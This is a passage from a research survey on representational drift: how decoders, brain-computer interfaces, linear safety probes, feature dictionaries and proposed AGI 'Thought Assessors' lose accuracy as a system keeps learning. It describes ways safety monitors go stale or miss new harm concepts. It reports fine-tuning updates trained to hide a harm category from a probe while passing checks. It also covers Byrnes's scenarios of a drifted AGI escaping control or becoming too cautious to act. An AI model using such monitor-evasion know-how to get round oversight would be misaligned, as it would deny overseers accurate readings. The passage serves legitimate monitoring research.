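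A simplified version works on the rotating code. In the Hebbian step, the decoder adds the current activity to a running total whenever it answers "A" and subtracts it whenever it answers "B". After many inputs, the decoder takes the total as its new reading direction and scales it back to the old length, which stands in for homeostasis. If A and B are equally common and the code has turned by 60 degrees, one round cuts the error to about 15 degrees and raises accuracy from 84.1 to 97.4 per cent. A second round brings the error below 1 degree. The method works because most of the decoder's answers were still right, so the total points mostly along the new axis.

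If the code turns by exactly 90 degrees before the decoder updates, right and wrong answers cancel out and the decoder has no signal to correct itself with. If the code turns further, most of the answers are wrong, and the decoder settles on the new axis with A and B reversed. It is then right only 2.3 per cent of the time, although its outputs look as clear-cut as before. A self-healing decoder therefore has to update frequently relative to the speed of the drift. Rule and O'Leary also let a group of decoders feed their partly corrected outputs back to one another, so that the group could correct a member that was making errors.

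Charles Micou and Timothy O'Leary explored the limits of this kind of tracking in *Statistics of cortical representational drift can enable robust readout*. They simulated neurons that each responded most strongly to one compass direction, and gave a decoder the true directions on the first day only. After that, the decoder had to infer the neurons' preferred directions from which neurons fired together. These correlations show how far apart two neurons' preferred directions are, but not where either points, because rotating every preferred direction by the same amount would leave the correlations unchanged. The decoder therefore also had to rely on its estimate from the day before.

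The decoder stayed accurate long after a fixed decoder had fallen to chance, but its errors built up from day to day and eventually reduced its accuracy. It stayed accurate for longer with larger populations of neurons, partly because the number of pairs to compare grows with the square of the number of neurons. It also did better when a few neurons jumped to new preferences than when all of them shifted slightly, because noise can easily hide a small shift. Micou and O'Leary estimate that jumps account for about 74 per cent of the changes in the mouse parietal recordings and 58 per cent in recordings from the visual cortex. They call this comparison preliminary.

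Micou and O'Leary's decoder is idealised, and they expect biological mechanisms to do no better. Artificial networks may also be harder to follow, because training by gradient descent tends to spread small changes over many weights. Micou and O'Leary suggest that concentrating each update on fewer weights might produce jumps that later layers could correct more easily.

### Brain-computer interfaces

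People already depend on decoders that have to follow a changing code. In an intracortical brain-computer interface, electrodes in the brain of a person with paralysis record the activity of neurons, and a decoder turns it into the movement of a cursor or another device. To calibrate the decoder, the user typically tries to make a series of movements on cue, and the cues are used to label each stretch of activity with the intended movement.

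The calibration often doesn't last. *Long-term unsupervised recalibration of cursor-based intracortical brain–computer interfaces* reports that neurons' baseline firing rates can change within minutes and their selectivity within days. These changes add up, and the interfaces often need recalibrating every day to keep performing well. *Using adversarial networks to extend brain computer interface decoding accuracy over time* notes that the user can't use the device normally during recalibration.

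Some of these decoder failures come from the electrodes rather than from representational drift. Electrodes shift slightly against the brain tissue and wear out, so an electrode may pick up different neurons from one day to the next even if no neuron has changed its role. Jensen, Harpaz and colleagues (2022), in *Long-term stability of single neuron activity in the motor system*, recorded single neurons in rats continuously for several weeks and found that their activity during well-practised movements was stable. Changes in the rats' behaviour could explain the small amount of drift they saw. If the human motor cortex is similar, many decoder failures come from the electrodes, and the failure rate is a poor guide to how fast an AI's code would drift. The methods of repair are still relevant, because a decoder faces much the same problem whether the neural code or the electrodes have changed.

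*Stabilization of a brain-computer interface via the alignment of low-dimensional spaces* (Degenhart, Bishop and colleagues, 2020) describes a way to correct for drift without labels for what the user intended. The method uses factor analysis to describe the activity on all the electrodes with a small number of shared factors. On a later day, it fits new factors and lines them up with the old ones by a Procrustes rotation, using the electrodes whose signals seem to have changed least. The original decoder then takes the realigned factors as input. The stable electrodes serve the same purpose as the reference inputs in the rotating example.

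In tests of the method, monkeys controlled a cursor with their brain activity while the recordings changed severely and abruptly. The monkeys regained proficient control under different kinds of instability and across multiple days. The method could outperform recalibration with labels, and it worked when the activity at the time contained little information about where the cursor was going. However, abrupt changes in some signals are easier to detect than slow drift in all of them, and a network in which every unit gradually changed would have no stable units to align to.

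Canonical correlation analysis has a different weakness, because it has to compare matching moments of matching movements. *Using adversarial networks* notes that movements in daily life rarely have clear beginnings and ends. Its method trains one network to transform the new activity until a second network can't distinguish it from the old. This compares the overall distribution of activity, so individual movements don't have to be matched.

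Matching distributions can fail when the code is symmetrical. In the example, A and B form two equally large clouds of points on opposite sides of zero. Rotating them by 60 degrees gives the same picture as rotating them by 240 degrees, except that A and B are swapped, so no amount of unlabelled data could show which rotation had happened. The two rotations could be told apart if A made up only a twentieth of the cases, because its cloud would be smaller, or if a handful of inputs were labelled.

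*From monkeys to humans* reports that several such methods have kept a fixed decoder accurate over long periods without labelled recalibration. They include NoMAD, developed by Karpowicz and colleagues, which aligns how activity changes from moment to moment. Most of this evidence comes from monkeys, but *Neural subspaces of imagined movements in parietal cortex remain stable* (Bashford, Rosenthal and colleagues, 2024) describes two people who imagined reaching for targets, one over 1,106 days and the other over 871. After aligning the recordings from every pair of days, the researchers found that the low-dimensional structure remained stable throughout. The study lasted longer than any of the mouse experiments covered here, and its recordings came from the parietal cortex, where single neurons drift so much in mice. But the task was simple and always the same, and realigning recordings of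 it is easier than keeping a device working through a person's daily life.

### From a cursor to a world model

A cursor on a screen has only two coordinates, and its user can see at once when it goes the wrong way. The decoders in the mouse experiments also read only a few known quantities. Nobody has used these methods to follow millions of unlabeled concepts, which Byrnes expects a brain-like AGI's world model to contain.

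The number of concepts may not be the main obstacle. If the whole code rotated rigidly, one matrix would make every old label usable again, including labels for concepts that did not appear in any reference input. For a layer of 10,000 units, a rotation has about 50 million adjustable numbers, but 10,000 sufficiently varied inputs would determine it, and more would help average out noise. Researchers could run that many inputs through an artificial network far more easily than they could show them to a mouse. They could also repeat each input exactly, record every unit without electrodes, and save the old activations.

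The number of reference inputs matters much more if concepts also move separately, as the partly preserved geometry in Si and Qin's networks suggests. Each concept then needs its own reference inputs, and researchers can't choose inputs for a concept they haven't identified. A concept that the system learned after researchers made the map has no earlier position to realign it to. Researchers could test a realignment on inputs left out of the fit, but a good result would mainly be evidence about concepts similar to those they had thought to include.

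Some of the concepts that matter most to an overseer, such as deception, would also be hard to evoke on purpose. If a researcher tells an AI to lie, the AI may represent that lie differently from deception it undertakes on its own initiative.

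## How well probes and feature dictionaries survive changes to a language model

Fine-tuned language models provide the closest available test of whether an interpretation stays accurate as an artificial system learns. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further, usually on much less data, to change how it behaves. Researchers who have both versions can record every unit in each, give both the same inputs, and use existing labels to test a probe trained on the original model. But the model is frozen before and after fine-tuning, so each comparison covers one bounded update rather than continual learning.

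### Which updates make a probe stale

In a large test of this kind, Duan (*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, 2026) trained linear probes on two small open models, Gemma-2-2B-it and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. One kind detected harmful requests and another detected personal information. The "refusal" probe separated unsafe requests from safe ones that sound alarming, and the "high-stakes" probe worked on synthetic examples. Duan then changed the models in twelve ways and applied the original probes to the changed models' activations.

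Five of the changes were forms of quantization, which stores a model's numbers less precisely to make it cheaper to run. The others used LoRA, a cheap kind of fine-tuning that leaves a weight matrix W as it is and trains a small correction to it:

W′ = W + BA

If a layer has 4,000 inputs and 4,000 outputs, W has 16 million entries, while B and A together have 128,000 at the size Duan used. Duan trained three such corrections, one each on general instructions, refusing unsafe requests and removing personal information from text. In three more conditions, Duan merged the same corrections permanently into W. In the last condition, called QLoRA, Duan trained a safety correction on a quantized model.

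Duan tested five versions of every probe at each of six layers. Some quantized versions of Gemma did not exist, which left 2,520 test cells, each covering one version of one probe at one layer after one update.

The score was AUC, the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen positive example (such as a harmful request) higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Duan counted a fall of 0.05 or more as a big drop, and an AUC below 0.70 after the update as an operational failure.

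Quantization did little harm. It led to big drops in 0.8 to 3.3 per cent of cells, depending on the type of quantization, and to no operational failures. After fine-tuning, big drops occurred in 43 per cent of cells with LoRA, merged or not, and in 54 per cent with QLoRA. About one in seven fine-tuned cells ended below 0.70. Big drops remained much more common after fine-tuning than after quantization for any cut-off between 0.03 and 0.07.

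The probes also differed greatly from one another:

| Probe | Median AUC before update | Big drops | AUC below 0.70 after update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal information | 0.85 | 57% | 28% |
| Harmful requests | 0.95 | 36% | 4% |
| High stakes | 0.98 | 21% | 4% |
| Refusal | 0.99 | 8% | 0% |

These rates include the quantized models, which made up a third of the cells but produced only 16 of the 768 big drops. For fine-tuning alone, the rate for personal information must have been at least 82 per cent. The personal information probe also started closest to 0.70, so a smaller drop was enough for it to count as a failure.

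Retraining a behaviour did not necessarily make the related probe inaccurate. The refusal probe stayed fairly accurate even when the update trained the model to refuse unsafe requests. Duan suspects that personal information is a narrow property that the model encodes in low-variance directions, which fine-tuning can easily shift. Duan also notes that two of the seven fine-tunes trained the model on text containing personal information.

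In most cases the updated activations still contained the information. When Duan trained new probes on them in 42 cells, the probes regained a median of 98 per cent of the lost AUC. Duan calls this representational drift. The stricter definition used by van der Veldt and colleagues would also require the model to perform the task as well as before, but these updates were partly meant to change what the model did.

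### Probes that outlast a large rotation

Other researchers have found more robust probes. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes on four base models to detect unsafe requests. Base models have learned to predict text but have not been trained as assistants. Tsatsos then tested the probes, unchanged, on two models derived from each base model: the developer's chat model and a reasoning model that DeepSeek made by fine-tuning the base model on 800,000 samples prepared with a stronger model.

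Tsatsos also measured how far the direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe prompt had turned. It had turned by 17 to 35 degrees. If the turn were the only change, a probe would keep a share cos θ of the separation between the two groups, as in the rotating example with concepts A and B. For two bell-shaped groups, this gives

AUC after = Φ(cos θ · Φ⁻¹(AUC before))

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. A turn of 35 degrees should therefore cut an AUC of 0.90 to about 0.853, just short of a big drop by Duan's standard. In fact, AUC on the main test set changed by between −0.011 and +0.027. The probes on the reasoning models kept 88 to 98 per cent of the separation, compared with the 82 to 86 per cent that the angles predicted. A probe is blind to movement at right angles to the direction it reads, and some of the turn may have been of that kind.

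The size of the turn did not predict the loss of accuracy. The turn also wasn't specific to safety, since most of the 38 control directions, built from unrelated properties such as whether a prompt began with "How", turned by similar amounts.

Differences in probe design may explain much of why one probe still worked after the model trained on 800,000 samples, while a small LoRA correction often spoils a probe. Duan read only the last token (a word or part of a word) of each prompt, at six fixed layers. Tsatsos averaged over the last eight tokens and chose the layer where the two groups separated best. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026), Shire and Kim also chose the best layer. AUC there changed by at most 0.006 across 18 tests, but it fell by up to 0.11 at other layers.

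Probes may also be durable because they partly detect alarming wording, which is the same whichever model processes the prompt. On a second set of prompts, Tsatsos found that the base models' probes wrongly flagged 29 to 42 per cent of harmless requests that sounded harmful. For one of the four model families, a simple classifier that saw only the text did nearly as well as the probe. A probe for deception would have to detect something about the model's own aims, which the prompt may not reveal, so that probe's durability could be quite different.

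### Predicting and repairing stale probes

Testing every probe after every update takes time, so Duan tried to predict which probes would fail. The predictors used only information available before the test, such as the type of update, the layer, the probe's original accuracy and how far apart the two groups of activations were. Duan trained them on some of the cells and used them to rank the rest by expected loss of AUC.

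When Duan withheld a whole family of updates from training, the correlation between predicted and actual rankings was 0.72, compared with 0.58 for the best simple method, which used average losses from similar cells. When Duan withheld one of the two language models, the figures were 0.67 and 0.64, so the predictors did barely better than a simple method on a new model. They could still save work by identifying the riskiest cells to check first. When only 30 per cent of cells could be checked, the predictors found up to 38 percentage points more of the big drops than simpler ways of choosing cells.

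Duan also tried to repair stale probes with realignment, as described for drifting neural codes, using unlabeled prompts run through both the old and the new model as reference inputs. Of the 216 cells in this experiment, 105 needed no repair, and realignment repaired the other 111. It failed when Duan replaced the fitted matrix with a random rotation or mismatched the pairs of activations, so its success depended on a real correspondence between the two models.

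A probe counted as repaired if it regained half the AUC it had lost or if its AUC rose above 0.70. Typical results were much better than these lenient criteria required. Probes for personal information returned to an AUC between 0.853 and 0.861, compared with 0.855 before the updates.

Realignment may work less well over longer training. Shire and Kim describe an anonymous submission that tested frozen probes across three successive stages of training in two models. Realignment recovered much of the lost accuracy, but it sometimes levelled off below a new probe's accuracy, and sometimes did worse than leaving the old probe unchanged.

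### When the ranking survives but the threshold does not

A probe in use has to either raise an alarm or stay silent, so its operators pick a threshold score. AUC takes no account of thresholds. If harmless prompts have bell-shaped scores with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the share of them that exceeds a threshold T is

1 − Φ((T − μ)/σ)

If a probe's scores on harmless prompts are normally distributed with mean μ = 0 and standard deviation σ = 1, and it flags scores above T = 2.33, it flags 1 per cent of harmless prompts. If an update then adds 1 to the score of every prompt, the probe flags 9.2 per cent of harmless prompts. Its AUC does not change, because the prompts keep the same ranking.

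Shire and Kim looked for this problem in 16 updates to publicly available models. They set each threshold to flag 1 per cent of harmless prompts and kept it fixed. The rate of false alarms at least doubled in ten of their 18 tests. In the worst case, when Mistral-7B went from its base version to its chat version, the rate rose from 1.01 to 15.12 per cent while AUC fell by less than 0.006. In one test, between two versions of Mistral's chat model, the share of harmful prompts that the probe caught instead fell from 74 to 37 per cent, though its AUC was still 0.97. None of the 18 probes was stale by Duan's criteria.

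When Shire and Kim fine-tuned Mistral-7B, the kind of training mattered more than the amount. At the layer where the false-alarm rate rose most, the rate reached 21 times its target after only 25 training steps on one set of safety data, compared with 1.6 times after 25 steps on general instructions. After 100 steps on the safety data, it was about ten times the target. A system that learns while in use might therefore make an alarm threshold unreliable very early, well before the first scheduled check.

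Researchers can easily detect this problem by running stored harmless prompts through the new model and putting the new mean and standard deviation of the scores into the formula above. In tests across many layers, this check flagged 92 per cent of the damaging changes and cleared 90 per cent of the others. A rule based on AUC flagged 2 per cent of the damaging changes.

Simply setting a new threshold on 1,000 stored harmless prompts brought the false-alarm rate back to within about 2 per cent of its target in all nine tests of base models. Realignment was less reliable. The false-alarm rate was still wrong by a factor of more than 1.5 in 13 of 27 tests with an orthogonal matrix, and in all 27 with a more flexible matrix. So a probe that Duan would count as repaired could still raise far too many alarms, or too few.

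Resetting the threshold also depends on the stored prompts being harmless. To flag 1 per cent of 1,000 prompts, the threshold must be near the tenth-highest score. If ten harmful prompts with very high scores get into the set, they push the threshold above the score of every harmless prompt. When Shire and Kim tried this, the probe caught less than 2 per cent of harmful requests.

They also trained updates specifically to hide one category of harm from the probe. For one of the three categories they targeted, three of five attempts succeeded without triggering either the AUC rule or the check on harmless prompts. Checking labelled harmful prompts from each category did expose these updates, but this requires labels for the hidden category. The same problem would arise without an attacker if a system's ordinary learning happened to move one concept and leave the rest in place.

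### Describing an input by its distance from fixed examples

Instead of repairing a probe after each update, researchers can build it on something that changes less. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026), Bakker and Louizos describe each input by how its activations compare with those for a fixed set of reference examples, which they call anchors. They join the activations from all of a model's layers into one long list g(x) for an input x, do the same for each anchor aᵢ, and compute the angle between the two:

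rᵢ(x) = arccos( g(x) · g(aᵢ) / (‖g(x)‖ ‖g(aᵢ)‖) )

Here ‖g(x)‖ is the length of the vector g(x). With 300 anchors, each input becomes a list of 300 angles, whatever the size of the model, and the probe learns from these angles. The idea is the same as in the chess pawn example, where rotating the points changed all their coordinates but not the distances between them.

Because the list always has the same form, a probe trained on one model can work on a separately trained one. In their main tests, on trivia and safety, Bakker and Louizos trained probes on some of six models and applied them to the others without using any labels from the new model. Probes that read the right answer to exam questions from a model's activations worked as well after transfer as probes trained on the model itself, with an AUC of 0.96. For probes that detect unsafe responses, transfer lowered the AUC from 0.95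 to 0.86 on one dataset and from 0.88 to 0.84 on another. Ordinary probes performed at chance when moved between two models with the same number of layers and units. These results are relevant to online learning because a system that had learned for years might differ from its earlier self as much as two separately trained models do.

Anchored probes also degraded less after fine-tuning. When Bakker and Louizos trained two Qwen models to refuse unsafe requests, ordinary probes on the smaller model lost 0.08 to 0.10 of AUC, while anchored probes lost 0.03 to 0.04. On the larger model, ordinary probes lost 0.05 to 0.08 and anchored probes lost at most about 0.01.

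The losses of the ordinary probes are surprising because Bakker and Louizos used the same prompts as Duan's refusal probe, the sturdiest of the four, and their larger model was one of the two Duan used. Duan's ranking of fragile and sturdy probes may therefore depend as much on the exact training data and settings as on the concept each probe detects.

Joining the layers seems to have contributed more to the improvement than the anchors did. On the larger model, anchored probes that read a single layer did worse than ordinary probes.

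Bakker and Louizos also ran the anchors through the updated model, so both sides of each comparison came from that model. If the update had only rotated each layer's code, every angle would have stayed the same and the probes would have lost no accuracy. The probes still lost accuracy, so the updates must have changed some angles as well as rotating the code. After longer fine-tuning of the smaller model, these probes lost more accuracy than probes that kept the old anchors.

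Probes sometimes failed completely when transferred to another model. Transferred probes that predicted whether a model would solve a maths problem had an AUC of 0.52 on GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, while probes trained on that model reached 0.79. On a test of common misconceptions, probes from every other model were close to chance on Llama-3.2-3B, although its own probe worked well. In both cases the model contained the information in a form that the old probe could not use. Researchers found these failures using labels for the new model, which transferring a probe is meant to make unnecessary.

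### Reusing a feature dictionary

A probe covers one property that somebody chose beforehand. A sparse autoencoder covers many, and people often call its list of features a dictionary. In the form given by *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025), it turns a set of activations x into features f and then rebuilds the activations from them:

f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts the two W matrices and the two b vectors to bring x̂ close to x, while a penalty keeps most features at zero. To test one model's dictionary on another model, one can replace the second model's activations with x̂ and measure how much worse that model predicts the next word.

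Early results were encouraging. Tsatsos cites 2024 work by Connor Kissane and colleagues, who applied a dictionary trained on the base version of Mistral-7B to its chat version. It preserved 98.85 per cent of the chat model's performance by this measure, compared with 99.01 per cent for a dictionary trained on the chat model itself. *Gemma Scope* (2024), which released a large collection of dictionaries for Google's Gemma 2 models, reports a similarly small difference for the 9-billion-weight version. It suggests that fine-tuning mostly changes how strongly a model uses its existing features and adds some new ones that matter less for predicting the next word.

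Gemma's first generation was an exception. Kissane and colleagues found that a dictionary for the base version of its 2-billion-weight model reconstructed the chat version's activations poorly. Dictionaries for the second generation did transfer. In *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024), replacing activations with the dictionary's reconstruction raised the prediction error by 0.863 in the base model and 0.886 in the chat model. The difference of 0.023 between the models was far smaller than the error added by using the dictionary in either one.

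Researchers now rely on this kind of reuse in much larger models. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) trained a dictionary of 2.1 million features on the base version of GPT-4o and used it to analyse later versions of the model. Reuse at that scale could save a lot of labelling.

But a good reconstruction doesn't show that the feature labels are still right. *Feature Drift* (Tsatsos, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues, 2026) found that, across three model families, dictionaries trained on the base model reconstructed the chat model's activations only 7 to 8 per cent worse, but individual features activated in different patterns.

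Prediction error is also an average over ordinary text, so it can barely change when a rare feature is lost. If a feature is active on one token in 100,000 and losing it raises the error on those tokens by 5, the average error rises by 0.00005, far too little to notice in any of these comparisons. A feature for an AI's plans to mislead its developers might be that rare.

Features and probes describe what a model represents at some point in its processing. A circuit is a group of components that together carry out one computation. Circuits seem to survive fine-tuning in many cases. In a 2024 study described by Tsatsos, Nikhil Prakash and colleagues traced how a model keeps track of which object has which property. After fine-tuning, the same components did the same job, only more strongly. In another 2024 study, Samyak Jain and colleagues found that fine-tuning on simple synthetic tasks made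 small changes on top of a model's existing abilities and left those abilities largely as they were.

Safety training may change a model's existing mechanisms more than other fine-tuning does. Tsatsos also cites Hoang Cuong Nguyen and colleagues (2026), who found that how a model computes a refusal depends on how its developers trained it, and that some methods produce a distinct mechanism. This fits Shire and Kim's finding that safety data disturbed their probes far more than general instructions did. An overseer might be able to reuse an old account of how a model tracks objects, but would have more reason to re-examine one of how it decides to refuse.

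### From one update to many

Most of these experiments compare a model before and after a single update, but a few follow a model through the usual stages of its training. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) examined four successive versions of OLMo-2-7B, whose developers published it at each stage. The accuracy of probes for information in the prompt rose from 0.79 to 0.95 after the first stage, when the model learned from example responses, and then levelled off. Similarly, in Shire and Kim's tests, the later stages of training for OLMo-2 and a similar model changed the false-alarm rate by less than a quarter. It may be easier to keep interpreting a model after its first training as an assistant than during it.

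The same paper followed another model through 2,400 steps of reinforcement learning on programming tasks. The model's success at recalling items from a long prompt fell from 59 to 51 per cent, while the performance of probes for those items showed no clear trend. This is the closest of these experiments to a long run of learning. But the researchers refitted the probes as the model changed, so the result shows that the information stayed available, without showing whether an old probe could still read it.

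Small losses could add up over many updates. In a space with thousands of dimensions, turns in unrelated directions combine roughly by multiplying their cosines. If each update turned a probe's direction by 30 degrees, about the size that Tsatsos measured for the reasoning models, the share of the signal left after n updates would be

(cos 30°)ⁿ ≈ 0.87ⁿ

After ten updates this is about 24 per cent, and an AUC that started at 0.90 would fall to about 0.62. These estimates may be too pessimistic, since the probes Tsatsos tested kept more of the signal than the angles predicted, and successive updates could partly cancel out.

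Some updates also change a model far less. Tsatsos examined versions of the same base models that other researchers had trained by reinforcement learning alone, and found that the activations for each prompt had a cosine similarity of at least 0.9998 with the originals. If each update changed a probe's direction by that little, turning it by 60 degrees would take about 3,500 updates, compared with about five if each update turned it by 30 degrees. But each of these small updates was a whole training run on a narrow kind of task, and an AGI that learned continually from everything it encountered might change much more in the same time.

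## When the concepts change and not only their encoding

Realignment assumes that the reference inputs mean the same thing to the system before and after a change, but the method cannot check this. Bakker and Louizos's anchored probes depend on a similar assumption about their anchors. A system that keeps learning can break the assumption by splitting a concept, merging two or moving a concept's boundary.

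### A monitor that still passes its test

Suppose developers train and test a monitor for "harm to a person" on descriptions of plans. Half the plans involve assault, poisoning or theft, and the rest are ordinary errands. The system's activity along one axis averages +1 for the harmful plans and −1 for the errands, with the same noise as in the earlier example of concepts A and B. The monitor raises an alarm when this activity is above zero, and it is right 97.7 per cent of the time.

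At this stage the system treats a scheme that shifts a pension fund's losses onto its savers as ordinary bookkeeping. Later it reads a lot of financial news and learns what such schemes do to people. It forms a finer concept, indirect financial harm, and represents it on a second axis at right angles to the first:

| Plan | Average activity before | Average activity after |
|---|---|---|
| Direct harm | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
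| Ordinary errand | (−1, 0) | (−1, 0) |
| Indirect financial harm | (−1, 0) | (−1, 2) |

The monitor reads only the first number. It is still right on 97.7 per cent of its old test set, but it raises an alarm for only 2.3 per cent of the pension schemes. If such schemes make up 30 per cent of all harmful plans, it catches about 69 per cent of harmful plans. The monitor also missed the pension schemes before the system learned that they hurt people, and its output has not changed since.

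Realignment does not help. If the whole code had also turned by 60 degrees, developers could use the old test set as reference inputs, undo the turn exactly and get the monitor back to 97.7 per cent, but it would still miss the pension schemes.

A reference set that included pension schemes would reveal a problem. The schemes' average position used to be the same as that of errands and is now 2 units away. No rotation can close that gap, so the fit leaves an error. But the developers would have needed to include pension schemes before they had any reason to. They also couldn't tell from the error whether the system had learned something true about these schemes or had become confused about them.

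When a concept's boundary moves, a realigned probe can fit well and keep its old label even though the concept's meaning has changed. Suppose developers train a probe to detect whether the system represents a patient as having consented to a treatment. They use clear cases, such as a patient who asked questions and then signed, and a patient who refused. Later, the system starts to treat ticking a box without reading the form as consent. It still classifies the clear cases as before, so realignment works as well as ever. The probe accurately detects what the system now treats as consent, but developers who see "consent" on their screen will understand the word in its old sense.

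Merged concepts are easier to detect. If the system stopped distinguishing a bluff at cards from a lie to its developers, a probe that used to separate the two would fail a test it once passed.

### Frozen Thought Assessors

Byrnes raises this problem for an AGI's motives as well as for monitoring. In his design, Thought Assessors score each thought, and the scores help determine which plans the AGI carries out. A stale Thought Assessor could therefore change what the AGI tries to do, whereas a stale monitor misinforms the people who watch it.

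Byrnes suggests training the Assessors by having the AGI watch YouTube videos in which people have labelled the moments when each Assessor should respond. The developers would then turn off the labelled videos, freeze the Assessors and set the AGI to work on problems. He isn't sure that this would work, because the world model that the Assessors read would keep growing and changing. The AGI might have to watch more labelled videos from time to time to keep the Assessors up to date.

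The worst case Byrnes describes is an AGI that relentlessly pursues "human flourishing" as scored by a single frozen Assessor. In the world model, that concept is only a fuzzy bundle of learned associations. As the AGI learned more, the Assessor might end up pointing at something random, and the AGI might wipe out humanity and fill the galaxy with paperclips. Byrnes gives this as one of several examples of what might go wrong and doesn't claim to know what would happen.

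Fresh labels have an advantage over realignment because they come from people, not from the system's earlier activity. In the harm example, new videos that included pension fraud could teach an Assessor to read the second axis. The labellers would have to think of including pension fraud, but they wouldn't have to know that the system's concept had changed. They could work from their own list of harms and add to it over time.

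Labels on videos may also teach the wrong concept, which Byrnes calls the first-person problem. A video might show Alice deceiving Bob, whereas the developers want an Assessor that responds when the AGI itself is being deceptive. Byrnes would welcome an AGI that dislikes being deceptive, but if it instead disliked people being deceptive, he would want to shut it down before it escaped human control. Developers could label the AGI's own actions instead, but some of those might be dangerous, and the labels would not distinguish saying something dishonest from getting caught saying it. By 2026 Byrnes had a vague idea for a solution but little hope that it would work.

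### Thirty thousand Assessors for reading only

Byrnes also proposes Assessors that would have no influence on what the AGI does. There might be 30,000, one for every word in the dictionary, each trained to judge whether the current thought relates to its word. Programmers would use their scores for testing, debugging and monitoring. He calls this "ersatz interpretability", since it gives people readings from the world model without explaining how the model works.

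As far as Byrnes knows, 10 million Assessors might add only 1 per cent to the computing an AGI needs. He also expects others could improve on a plain list of words, for example by using the hundreds of thousands of human-labelled concepts in Cyc, a database of common-sense knowledge.

A large set of readings could help when a concept has split. If the AGI considered a pension scheme, the Assessor for "harm" might stay low while those for "pension", "loss" and "conceal" rose, and a programmer could guess what the plan was about. Training would put no direct pressure on the AGI to keep these scores low, because they would not count towards its reward. But each of the 30,000 Assessors could become outdated in the same way as the one for "harm", and a wrong reading of "conceal" would look just like a correct one. Byrnes worries that Thought Assessors may give a small and distorted view of the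 world model.

A dictionary of existing words has no entry for a concept that the AGI invented. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher who replied to Byrnes in a comment thread, expects that people could understand such concepts once they encountered them, just as someone who grew up in a desert could learn the concept of snow on first seeing some. In Wentworth's view, natural concepts summarise information that is repeated in many places in the world. "Daytime", for instance, summarises how light readings across a neighbourhood rise and fall together. On this view, an AI that learned from the same world should form the same kind of concepts.

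Byrnes is mildly sceptical. He expects an AGI to need some concepts that people can't make sense of, and concepts for things that don't exist yet but that it might build. If Wentworth is right, people could always label a new concept given enough examples of it, and the remaining difficulty would be noticing that it had appeared.

### Signs that a concept is breaking down

Byrnes is cautiously optimistic that a simple algorithm could watch an AGI's thoughts and detect an "edge case", where its learned concepts and preferences stop working properly. He suggests four signs to look for:

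- A Thought Assessor's prediction has a wide spread, which indicates uncertainty.
- Assessors that usually agree begin to diverge in new ways.
- The AGI's estimate of how good a plan is keeps swinging between better and worse than expected as it attends to different aspects of the plan, much as a person feels torn.
- The world model settles into a state that it considers very improbable, which indicates confusion.

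These signs should work best while a concept is failing, and may not appear once the system has settled on a new one. By the end of the pension example, the system models such schemes well, so it should show no conflict or confusion. The spread of the harm Assessor's prediction may not widen either. If the frozen Assessor computes both its score and its spread from the first axis alone, a pension scheme gives it the same input as an errand, and it will score both as harmless with a narrow spread.

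Disagreement between Assessors is more promising. Another of Byrnes's suggested Assessors judges whether an ethical person would plausibly do what the plan involves. If that Assessor reacted to the pension scheme and the harm Assessor did not, the mismatch could alert the programmers that one of the two was probably wrong, but it would not show which.

Byrnes admits that he has no good answer for what to do once the alarm sounds. The AGI could reject any plan that triggers it. An AGI too cautious to act would be mostly harmless, unless it was in charge of something that needed action, such as a crashing aeroplane. But its developers would presumably reduce its caution until it became useful, and the remaining caution might not be enough to keep it safe.

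The algorithm could instead shut the AGI down and print out its activations, so that programmers could work out what it was thinking and score the plan by hand. Byrnes doubts the programmers would have the speed, the staff or the tools to do this as often as he expects the alarm to sound.

A third possibility is an AGI that wants to ask for clarification when it is unsure, as a helpful person would. It could use all its intelligence to decide when to ask and how to make itself understood. But the wish to ask depends on concepts in the world model, including what counts as a genuine answer and what to do if the supervisor is drunk, and these can shift too. Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, argued in 2017 that a helpful AI would tend to correct such errors in itself because it would want to have the preferences that people want it to have. Byrnes tends to doubt that the AGI's idea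 of what it means for people to want something would drift back once it had drifted. He says he doesn't know of a fourth option.

### Old features put to new use

Fine-tuned language models provide some evidence on whether features keep their meaning. Galichin and colleagues, whose dictionaries for base models reconstructed the chat models' activations almost as well, went on to ask whether the same features were active in both. They ran identical text through each pair of models and kept the tokens on which the two activations differed most, with a cosine similarity below 0.9. These made up about 13 to 17 per cent of the text, depending on the layer. They then computed the overlap between the sets of active features:

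overlap = (features active in both) / (features active in either)

The overlap was between 0.1 and 0.5. Their dictionaries use exactly 100 features for each token, so the two models shared about 18 to 67 of them. The reconstructions were still fairly good on these tokens, with an error of 0.3 to 0.7 times the difference between the two models. Galichin and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning mainly changes when existing features are active and seldom adds new ones.

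Galichin and colleagues tested this on refusals, using the 2-billion-weight version of Gemma 2. Earlier research had found a single direction in a chat model's activations that controls refusal. Removing it stops the model from refusing harmful requests, and adding it makes the model refuse harmless ones. Galichin's team listed the 64 dictionary features that responded most specifically to harmful requests in the chat model, and the 64 that did so in the base model. Only five features were on both lists.

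They then tried to rebuild the refusal direction from each list. Removing the version built from the chat model's list cut the share of safe responses to harmful requests from 100 per cent to about 10 per cent, while removing the base model's version cut it only to about 70 per cent. Adding the chat version made the model refuse about half of a set of harmless requests, compared with fewer than 5 per cent for the base version. So features that the dictionary had learned from the base model, and that responded little to harmful requests there, now helped to produce refusals. A label based on how such a feature behaved in the base model would at best be incomplete.

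The experiment doesn't show that refusal consists entirely of reused features. The rebuilt direction had a cosine similarity of 0.51 with the real one, so it captured only about a quarter of the real direction's squared length, and new features could account for some of the rest. The base model has no chat format, so the researchers had to read its activations at a different kind of token, which may explain part of the difference between the lists. They found the repurposed features because they already knew that the chat model had learned to refuse. The method can show that a feature has taken on a role in a behaviour, but somebody has to choose the behaviour first.

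### Activations that look the same

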